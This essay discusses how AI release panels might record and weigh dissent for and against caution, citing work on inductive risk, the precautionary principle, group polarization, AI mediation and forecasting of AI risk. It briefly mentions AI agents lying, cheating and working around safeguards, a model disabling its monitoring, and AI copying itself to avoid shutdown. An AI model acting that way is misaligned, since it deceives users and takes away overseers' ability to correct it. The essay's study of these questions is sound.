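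Mill gives no reason to act on every opinion equally. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for telling an angry mob the same thing outside a corn dealer's house. Someone who agrees with him about free discussion can still hold that it should take less evidence to delay a release than to approve one.

A more modern reason to publish dissent is that useful advice nearly always contains value judgments, which outsiders can't easily examine if a committee presents only its conclusion. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses a proposal by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk that expert bodies publish dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does.

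### How sure one needs to be

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic account of how values get into scientific conclusions. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. Rudner argues that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, one should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

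If wrongly accepting the claim that a powerful AI model is safe could kill many people, a dissenter who wants the panel to accept it needs a lot of evidence, while a cautious dissenter needs only enough to cast doubt on it. But this argument doesn't always favor caution, because the evidence each side needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the worst a model could do is garble some reports, and withholding it would leave hospitals with a much worse system, the cautious dissenter should need more evidence.

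Rudner's critics replied that scientists don't need to accept any hypothesis. They can report a probability and let someone else decide whether it is high enough. Rudner answered that to report a probability is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This answer is a bit hasty, since a small error in a reported probability may not matter to anyone. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because of how they have to communicate their results.

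Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, has what seems to me the more useful reply for a review panel.

She points out that researchers make value judgments before they have a probability to report. In animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, they must choose how large a difference in cancer rates counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors.

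AI testers also have to choose whether to count doubtful cases. Suppose a tester reads 1,000 records of a model's behavior and finds 4 clear attempts to deceive the user and 16 doubtful ones. The rate of deception is 0.4% without the doubtful cases and 2% with them. If the company's limit is 1%, the tester in effect decides whether the model meets it, and may not tell the panel that there was a choice.

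The panel may mistakenly count the stakes twice. Suppose its best estimate of the risk is 3%, and a delay is worthwhile above 5%, a threshold that is low because the harm would be so large. If members also raise their estimate to 6% because of the size of the harm, they will delay a model that they should release according to their own best estimate. The tester can reduce this problem by reporting both 0.4% and 2% and explaining the difference, which leaves whoever sets the threshold to account for the stakes.

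### When dissent does harm

Inductive risk concerns how much evidence a claim needs. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, use it to argue that some dissent makes a field worse at finding the truth. Researchers may have to answer the same bad objections again and again, and may become afraid to study a subject or state their conclusions firmly. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful in this way if it meets all four of these conditions:

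- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

One of Biddle and Leuschner's examples is bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles estrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is particularly insensitive to estrogen. That choice made a false alarm less likely, which benefited the manufacturers, but made the studies more likely to miss a danger to the public. It also violated a standard in toxicology, which is why Biddle and Leuschner call the research biased and not merely influenced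 by values.

These four conditions count against anti-caution dissent much more than cautious dissent. Suppose most of the panel thinks a model is dangerous and one member disagrees. If the dissenter is wrong, the public could suffer severely, while the company would have gained from the release. Shoddy research that favors the company's interests would then meet the remaining conditions. A cautious dissenter who wrongly calls a safe model dangerous mostly imposes a loss on the company, so the third condition wouldn't apply and the dissent wouldn't meet all four, even if the dissenter had invented all their data.

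Biddle and Leuschner offer sufficient conditions for dissent to be harmful, not necessary ones, so they leave open whether cautious dissent can also be harmful. But a tool that used their conditions to screen dissent would in practice screen out only dissent against caution.

The conditions also fit AI less well than chemicals. If an AI system killed everyone, the company's owners would die too, so the risks would not fall entirely on people other than those who profit. The owners could still be reckless, since they would keep most of the profits if nothing went wrong, but they would have more reason to care about the danger than a manufacturer whose product harms only strangers. The condition about standards is harder to apply because AI researchers have no agreement on how to test for a loss of control comparable to the one toxicologists have had decades to reach on how to choose test rats.

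Whether bad dissent does harm also depends on who spreads it. Biddle and Leuschner observe that a badly argued attack on Einstein's account of simultaneity would barely affect physics, since no powerful group has money at stake and nobody would summon physicists before Congress. A weak objection in a company's confidential record also has little effect, but if it were on a public platform, a lobby could repeat it for years. Campaigners for caution can spread weak arguments too. If researchers feared being called reckless, they might overstate a danger, as some climate scientists have apparently understated their results to avoid accusations of alarmism.

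### Can anyone identify bad dissent reliably?

De Melo-Martín and Intemann write in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) that protecting sound policies by trying to discourage dissent is "misguided and dangerous." In their book *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they criticize the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent.

*When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller 2021) contains some objections to Biddle and Leuschner, whose test for bad dissent looks for research that favors producers. The test misses people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or spread unfounded fears about childhood vaccines. They are clear examples of bad dissenters, but their claims hurt drug companies. Even climate dissent helps some producers and hurts others, since companies that sell alternative energy gain from the limits on fossil fuels that dissenters oppose. The same is true of AI, where a rule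 against publishing model weights could help a company that keeps its own weights secret.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubt that violations of standards are easy to identify. Two groups may accept the same rule about discarding noise but disagree about whether a pattern in the data is noise. If the majority decides who has violated the rule, it can treat the disagreement itself as proof of bad research.

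Biddle and Leuschner give only sufficient conditions for harmful dissent, so missing some harmful dissent does not refute their account. Wrongly excluding legitimate dissent is a bigger problem for a tool. Suppose 10 of 100 anti-caution objections are harmful, and a test catches 8 of them but also flags a fifth of the other 90. It would classify 80 of the 100 objections correctly, but 18 of the 26 it excluded, more than two-thirds, would be legitimate.

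*On epistemically detrimental dissent* proposes a different test, in which the core elements of harmful dissent are skewed research and effective public dissemination. It argues that severe consequences and outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient. This test is much more neutral, because a frightening claim based on a rigged experiment would meet it as easily as a reassuring one. However, someone must still recognize that the research is skewed.

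Miller keeps the idea of unfair risk but drops the focus on producers. He considers dissent inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or uses unworkable standards of evidence. When the two sides disagree about what the risks are, he would rely on the view more likely to rest on knowledge. Signs of knowledge include basic assumptions shared among researchers, several independent kinds of evidence, and agreement among people with different politics and employers.

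That works fairly well for HIV but much less well for AI. Opponents of a slowdown often argue that it would raise the risk of catastrophe by helping less careful developers. A group would have to settle whether a slowdown would raise or lower that risk before it could decide whether these opponents are distributing risk unfairly, and AI researchers have no consensus on the answer.

### Precaution has risks too

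The precautionary principle is an attempt to put the burden of proof on one side in advance. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, a group of environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin issued a stronger version, which makes the proponent of an activity bear the burden of proof.

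In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle as sensible, almost a truism. He objects that the strong version forbids everything, because it rules out any action that creates a possible risk, and both regulating and not regulating create such risks. Strict testing of new drugs protects people from unsafe ones but keeps sick people waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

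In Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water, a stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. Some economists think expensive regulation also causes deaths, because people with less money have worse health. One disputed estimate is that spending $200 million could lead to nearly 30 deaths. A regulator who took every worst case seriously could then neither tighten the limit nor leave it unchanged.

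He thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have much more than missing a gain of the same size. This is a good reason to protect anti-caution dissenters. A patient harmed by a new treatment can be identified and may have a lawyer, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a withheld AI system had helped researchers find a drug two years earlier. Someone has to argue on their behalf, and may well be the only person doing so.

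However, the risks on each side need not be equal. Suppose delaying a model would certainly cause a million deaths by postponing medical advances, but would remove any chance of the model killing a billion people. If that chance is 3%, the delay prevents 30 million expected deaths and is clearly worthwhile, but if it is 0.01%, the delay prevents only 100,000 and is a terrible mistake. Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that always favors caution, but the choice in this case still depends on the probability, which the two sides disagree about most.

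### Speculative warnings and unreliable numbers

Scientific standards of evidence can also work against caution. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes rumors about a defendant even when they are somewhat informative. Science excludes evidence that a perfectly rational person would use, so some individuals reach the truth sooner. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before a scientific consensus emerged.

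If governments wait for that kind of consensus before acting, the delay hurts whichever side is giving the warning. Cotra thinks rules that require it have "a serious chance of getting us killed" when applied to AI, because the field changes faster than researchers can study it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

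Still, Cotra would not relax the rules, because she expects that doing so would produce vaccine bans and other bad policies more often than thoughtful AI regulation. Arrhenius is also a selective example, because people remember the early warnings that turned out to be right. Judging whether slow standards do more harm than good would also require counting the false alarms they stopped. Cotra hopes research can catch up, since AI agents have already provided thousands of public examples of lying, cheating and working around safeguards.

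Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, are more skeptical of speculative warnings. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, none of which works for human extinction from AI. Insurers use past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction from AI. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely among forecasters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38% or less.

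A forecaster's record doesn't help much either, because someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could still have an excellent one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

They add a moral premise that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and conclude that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions. They examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but treat reasons for underestimating it as outside the scope of their essay. In their view, governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

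The argument about forecasts is a convincing warning against trusting a precise number, but it supports the policy conclusion much less well. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that uncertainty weakens claims on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can know that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk". A government also can't avoid the question of how large the risk is by ignoring forecasts. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% risk, a government that declines it is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

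The moral premise has a similar weakness, because releasing a dangerous system also imposes risk on people who could reasonably object to it. One could reply that governments need a special justification for using force, and that companies don't use force when they release a model. That is a serious reason to hold laws to a stricter standard than a company's own decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies. But it would be a poor reason to leave a cautious estimate out of the panel's record.

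### Evidence that exists only afterward

A rule that every dissent must include documented evidence is neutral in form, because it applies equally to both sides. But if a tool accepts only records of past harm, it excludes a warning about an unprecedented catastrophe until the warning is useless. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that with existential risks, "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late".

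In his condition about workable standards, Miller argues that a standard of evidence is unacceptable if people know in advance that it will probably rule out a particular result. His example begins with a 2001 experiment in which almost all the ladybugs that ate a genetically modified corn had died after eight days. In a later experiment, an industry-employed researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs. Requiring a documented catastrophe before recording a warning fails Miller's condition because people know it will probably rule out the cautious side's warnings.

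Dissenters who think a company is being too cautious also struggle to produce evidence. If the company withholds a safe model, evidence of the mistake may never come, whereas a dangerous release does produce evidence, though too late. Nobody can document the benefits of a model that nobody used, so a mistaken precaution can last for years unnoticed. Requiring documented benefits would therefore exclude these dissenters as unfairly as requiring documented harm would exclude cautious ones, though a small trial or a competitor's release might eventually show that they were right.

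It would be better to require evidence that could exist before the decision. A dissenter arguing for caution might cite a test in which the model disabled its monitoring, and one arguing against caution might cite a limited trial in which the model helped doctors without incident. Each could also name a result that would change their mind. This requirement would still favor dissenters with access to the model and enough money to test it, so a panel that wants to be fair may have to pay for some of the tests itself.

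### What a group could do with both dissenters

The simplest option is to treat both sides equally throughout. The panel records dissents from both sides in the same way and requires as much evidence to release a model as to withhold it. This is reasonable when wrongly releasing a model and wrongly withholding it would be about equally bad and people could correct either mistake. It also leaves little room for manipulation. But when release could cause a catastrophe, requiring equal evidence amounts to judging that a needless delay would be as bad as the catastrophe.

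Unequal admission means making it harder for one side to get its dissent on record. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions could justify doing this to dissent against caution, and Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of evidence could be stretched to justify doing it to dissent in favor of caution. Because each side can argue for excluding the other, a group should want a very reliable test before it excludes anyone, and none of the proposed tests is that reliable. A public platform facing an organized campaign might still limit how often anyone can repeat an answered objection, provided the limit applies to both sides.

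Channels that protect only one side, such as the whistleblower protections in SB 53, are a milder form of unequal protection because they protect cautious employees without taking protection away from their opponents. They are harder to justify at a company whose leaders favor caution, because an employee there who thinks a restriction is a mistake may also need protection.

The arguments fit best with recording all dissent in the same way but requiring different amounts of evidence to act on it. The panel would record each dissenter's claim, reasons and probability in the same form, as Mill's argument requires, and set the amount of evidence it needs before acting according to the stakes, as Rudner's argument requires. It would also have options between release and refusal. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might lead to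 more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to regulation. A single warning could then justify another week of testing without delaying the release for a year.

Under this arrangement, much of the dispute becomes about where to set the threshold. Even if everyone's views are recorded fairly, whoever sets it can leave the cautious dissenter with almost no influence by choosing 50%, or let that dissenter win almost every time by choosing 0.01%. The panel should therefore set the threshold before it knows who will dissent, and record objections to the threshold as well as to the decision.

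## Experiments on minority views in human groups and AI-mediated discussion

Even if a panel records every dissent in the same form, people may respond differently to a dissenter who warns of danger than to one who sees none. An experiment could check this by giving both dissenters equally good arguments and comparing how often each changes the group's decision. Psychologists have studied dissent for more than half a century, but they have rarely compared dissenters on opposite sides of a question in this way.

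### Consistent minorities and devil's advocates

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues published an experiment in which groups of six people named the color of a slide 36 times. Every slide was blue. Two members of each group were actors, and in some groups they always said "green". The other four said "green" in about 8% of their answers, compared with 0.25% in groups without actors, and about a third of them said "green" at least once. When the actors said "green" only two-thirds of the time, the others did so in about 1% of their answers, so a minority had much more influence if it was consistent.

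In a second experiment, participants also judged shades between blue and green in private. Those who had heard the consistent actors called more of the shades green, and the effect was larger among people who had never said "green" aloud. A public vote may therefore understate how much a dissenter has changed people's minds.

The actors in Moscovici's experiment were wrong to call the blue slides green, so persistence evidently helps mistaken minorities too. Moscovici's team didn't test the reverse case, in which a minority calls green slides blue. The direction of the dissent might not have mattered, because nobody loses anything by misnaming a color, but the lack of stakes also makes it hard to draw conclusions about warnings of catastrophe.

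Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared such advocates with real dissenters in two papers published in 2001. Real dissenters led people to think of more original ideas, while devil's advocates tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed. Even an advocate who really held the assigned view prompted fewer original ideas than someone who disagreed without being assigned to, perhaps because everyone could treat the assigned argument as a performance.

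Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three on a business decision. Groups usually preferred to read information that supported the option they already favored. A member who really favored another option reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

Both teams compared kinds of dissent but not dissent in different directions, so they can't show whether a sincere warning works better than a sincere reassurance. But a panel of ten people who agree, whether they are cautious or optimistic, probably shouldn't expect much from assigning one of them to argue the other side.

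Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reported in 1988 that in mock juries, a faction favoring acquittal tends to win over more jurors than an equally large faction favoring conviction. This advantage appeared when jurors were instructed to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and largely disappeared when they were instructed only to decide which side had the better evidence. So the burden of proof can give one of two equally large factions more influence, even when the rules of discussion are the same for both. If a company's rule is to release a model unless someone demonstrates a danger, the people who favor release may have the same advantage as the jurors who favored acquittal.

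### Shifts toward risk and toward caution

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, gave people imaginary dilemmas. In one, an engineer can keep a secure job on a modest salary or join a new company that would pay far more if it survived. Participants chose the lowest chance of the company's survival at which they would recommend the new job, first alone and then as a group. The groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average when alone, although most people at the time expected committees to be timid.

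Other researchers repeated the result and named it the "risky shift". The name was a little misleading, because groups became more cautious on a few dilemmas, including one about whether an engaged couple who had begun to disagree sharply should marry. Stoner later wrote new dilemmas and found that groups tended to become more cautious on those where their members already leaned toward caution. In 1969 Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes. After group discussion, French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more, and their unfavorable views of Americans became more unfavorable. By 1976, when David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the research, "group polarization" had become the usual name for the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction it already leans.

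Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, summarize the two main explanations. One is social comparison, in which people notice the group's norm and adjust their position, either to be better liked or because they conclude the group must be right. The other is that members of a group leaning one way mention more arguments for that side, so the group hears a lopsided selection.

The second explanation is easy to illustrate. Suppose four panelists lean toward releasing a model, and each knows three arguments for release and one against, all different. Each starts with two more arguments for release than against it. After they share everything, each knows 12 for and 4 against, a difference of eight. If a fifth panelist who knows one argument for release and three against joins them, the totals are 13 and 7, and the difference is only six. Swap "for" and "against" throughout, and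 a cautious group with one anti-caution dissenter gives the same numbers. (Counting arguments is crude, of course, since one good argument can outweigh ten bad ones.)

In a 1978 experiment by Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein, groups were split evenly into two opposing camps, and the camps moved toward each other instead of toward an extreme. This result is the best experimental reason to expect that preserving dissent restrains whichever side starts ahead. If so, preserving dissent would make a release panel at a company eager to ship more cautious and a gathering of AI safety leaders less cautious. The Harvard audience that became more worried during a book discussion may have been an example of polarization, although the speakers' arguments could also explain the change.

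The early experiments are weaker evidence because they mostly used imaginary choices with no consequences for the participants. Restraining a group also doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When members have separate evidence that supports the same conclusion, they should become more confident together, and a dissenter who stops them does harm.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

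Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system that writes a statement on a group's behalf. They call it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions of debate. It works like this:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
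2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from their opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best few.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft and rank new versions, and the participants vote again.

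Each question takes about 15 minutes. Over 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. Seventy-five groups compared the system's first statement with one written by a human mediator, a trained participant with a financial incentive, and preferred the system's 56% of the time.

The team measured whose views the statements reflected by placing each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimating how much weight the minority's opinions had in determining the statement's position. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its weight in the first statements was 0.29, in proportion to its size. After the critiques, its weight was 0.36. If the majority's opinions are at +1 and the minority's at −1, the average statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28. The researchers interpret this as the first draft appealing to the majority, the minority objecting, and the revision making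 concessions.

This helps anyone who wants the written statement to include dissent, but the participants' own views tended to move toward the majority. Where a group initially disagreed, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in only 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. A panel that used the system could end up with a statement that treats the dissenting position generously even though no member still holds it.

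Whether that is a success depends on why the dissenter changed their mind, which is hard to tell from a vote. The team also had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement didn't change. A tool that only displays everyone's view may be better than the machine at preserving dissent, at least over an hour. A panel could also use the machine and store the original opinions, so that later readers can see who disagreed before anyone drafted a compromise.

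The experiments covered thousands of questions, so minorities presumably fell on both sides of plenty of them. But Tessler and colleagues sorted people by whether they were in the majority and whether they agreed with a proposition, not by how cautious their position was. Agreeing could mean favoring a precaution, such as the UK reaching net zero emissions, or a large and perhaps risky change, such as privatizing the National Health Service. The team checked whether statements that leaned toward "agree" pulled participants in that direction and found no clear evidence that they did. Their data are public, so someone could inexpensively label the questions on which one side is plainly more cautious and check whether cautious minorities also get a weight of 0.36.

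The weights also depend on the voting rule. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that changing the rule could explicitly amplify minorities. An earlier version of the system could use rules ranging from equal weight for everyone to considering only the most dissatisfied participant. Any of these rules could be neutral between caution and its opponents, though the last would favor whichever side expressed more dissatisfaction.

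Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, worries in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people will question a machine's statement less if they think the machine is impartial. He calls the risk a "consensus machine". Independent raters found the system's statements less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion, so people might be slower to notice a bias in the system than in a human mediator.

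### Summaries that leave minorities out

Most organizations that summarize opinions with AI will probably ask an ordinary language model for a summary, without a simulated election or a round of critiques. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested 18 models on this simpler task. They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had another 4,500 people judge sample summaries. They trained a small model on those judgments to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

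To study minority opinions more closely, the researchers gathered 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They first identified minorities by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented these minority opinions worse, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers then used software to find unusual opinions, and the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they drew opinions at random as a control, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

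The overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07, so these gaps are larger than they look. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) add in *Position* that minority views are often scarce in the text models learn from.

The two teams measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the Habermas Machine's generous 0.36. In the DeepMind study, the minority was the smaller side of a disagreement. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the people who felt they were in a minority often held fairly ordinary opinions, such as being unsure what tariffs would do. The software looked for unusual reasoning within each side, and picked out a person who thought tariffs would help restart conversations about race. The people it picked out hardly overlapped with those who felt they were in a minority. Including everyone is also harder in a summary of 1,000 opinions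 than in a summary of five, and Zhu and colleagues' participants had no chance to object to a draft.

For the AI debate, losing unusual reasoning may matter more than losing a few votes. A cautious panelist who has noticed one odd test result is likely to look like an outlier on their own side, and so is an anti-caution panelist who has noticed that a proposed safeguard would disable a hospital's software. The researchers didn't compare people on the two sides of the tariff question, even though they recorded each person's position. Their AI question asked how AI had changed people's lives, so it had no sides to compare.

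### Does the summarizer have an opinion of its own?

If a model tends to favor or oppose AI regulation, its summaries could represent one side's minorities better than the other's, even under a rule that looks neutral. No one appears to have measured this directly. Researchers who asked language models general political questions mostly got left-of-center answers, but opinion on AI doesn't follow party lines closely enough for those results to reveal much about a model's leaning on AI regulation.

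Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) provide the most suggestive evidence in *HABERMOLT*. They built a public platform where AI agents debate on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions for debates the user may not know about. In one debate, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Across the platform, opinions that agents wrote on their own resembled one another more (an average similarity of 0.745) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649), though only 33 opinions were based on such interviews. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as repetitive.

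Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing what it knew about the user. The shared phrase is not enough to tell which side that view would favor, since the sentence could continue with "urgent" or "premature". Either way, the model would have poorly represented a user with an unusual opinion, and the debate would have looked more unanimous than its users were.

An AI model that favors one side can also change what people think. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported on 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favor one answer. The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterward. Unusually, the researchers tested both directions, with some assistants arguing that social media was good and others that it was bad,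 and each moved people toward the view it argued for.

The companies that make the leading models also have positions on pacing AI. Their models may not favor these positions in their output, but the possibility is a reason to check before using a model to summarize a debate about slowing its maker down.

A researcher could test this without participants by collecting 70 opinions in favor of a slowdown and 30 against, matched for length and quality, and having several models summarize them. The researcher would then repeat the test with the numbers reversed. If a model gave the minority a weight of 0.35 when it favored a slowdown and 0.25 when it opposed one, the model would not be applying a neutral rule.

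### AI that argues back

A model can also add dissent to a discussion instead of summarizing existing views. Xia and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, compared two kinds of AI helper in online discussions of Dutch climate policy. One looked for common ground and suggested compromises. The other used profiles built from a national survey of over 12,000 people to identify which viewpoint was missing. It then argued from that viewpoint, using evidence from a prepared collection of documents. Groups of four discussed either compulsory energy improvements for homes or more offshore wind power, in rounds of two and a half minutes. The AI posted a message after each round.

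With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had initially leaned. The largest shift was in a group where three of the four members opposed the policy. With the AI that raised missing views, most groups became more moderate. Participants also rated this second AI higher for bringing in new arguments (5.17 against 3.98 on average) and, by a smaller margin, for making it easier to express an unpopular view (4.50 against 3.86).

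This is what the older research on polarization would predict, but the experiment involved only 16 master's students, and the team calls its findings descriptive rather than conclusive. The team also didn't assign the groups' initial leanings, so the experiment can't show whether the AI restrains supporters and opponents of a precaution equally. Climate policy is also an awkward test of caution, because an opponent of offshore wind might be dismissing the danger of climate change or worrying about harm to the sea.

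Other teams have used language models as devil's advocates. In a 2024 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, groups assessed whether defendants were likely to reoffend, with help from an AI model's predictions. A language model that argued against those predictions showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on them. It would argue for more caution in some cases and less in others, depending on the prediction, which makes it more neutral than a bot that always asks about the risks of going ahead. Researchers can check whether the objections improved these decisions because they know whether past defendants reoffended, but they have no such record for an unprecedented catastrophe.

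Nemeth's results suggest that artificial dissenters will have limited influence, because everyone knows they don't believe what they argue. The Delft students' ratings fit this fairly well, since the AI's arguments seemed to affect the students more than its presence did. This may help a group that wants the information without the social pressure.

It is also unclear whether more moderate opinions are better. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine. Their prototype argues the opposite of whatever the user believes, without trying to bring the user to the middle. They describe its design but haven't yet shown how it affects people. In principle, it would treat people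 who fear AI and people who dismiss that fear the same way, assuming the underlying model argues both cases equally well.

### Forecasters who failed to persuade each other

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute are about AI risk itself. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, worked in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to converge on good predictions.

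The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then, and another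 doubted that written comments suited such complicated questions. A better-designed exchange might have moved people more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. For an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. These results favor the experts, who were the more worried group. However, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 short-term questions resolved so far, and accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk people saw.

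The second study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the Institute published it in 2024. Eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, worked with eleven "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. The table shows each group's median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

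| Group | Median time spent | Start | End | Change in percentage points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 31 hours | 25% | 20% | −5 | Down by a quarter |
| Skeptics | 80 hours | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.02 | Up by a fifth |

The two groups moved by similar factors in odds, but the concerned group moved 250 times as far as the skeptics in percentage points. Both descriptions are accurate, but a tool that displayed only percentage points would make it look as if the skeptics were immovable and had won the argument. Events outside the discussion also caused some of the change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because the release of GPT-4 had made governments and the public pay more attention to the risk.

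The organizers had thought the groups might disagree because they misunderstood each other or expected different things in the next few years. Neither explanation held up well. Each side could summarize the other's arguments accurately. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

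The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about more basic assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. On a broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the groups' medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

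Many skeptics also thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so a panel shouldn't assume that a low forecast means opposition to precautions. If the action threshold were 0.1%, both groups' final medians would justify the precaution, but at 1% the skeptics' median would be too low.

Humans show this kind of stubbornness too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. A minority view protected by a dissent-preserving tool may therefore survive a long and fair exchange whether or not it is right, and the panel will probably still have to decide while both views have supporters.

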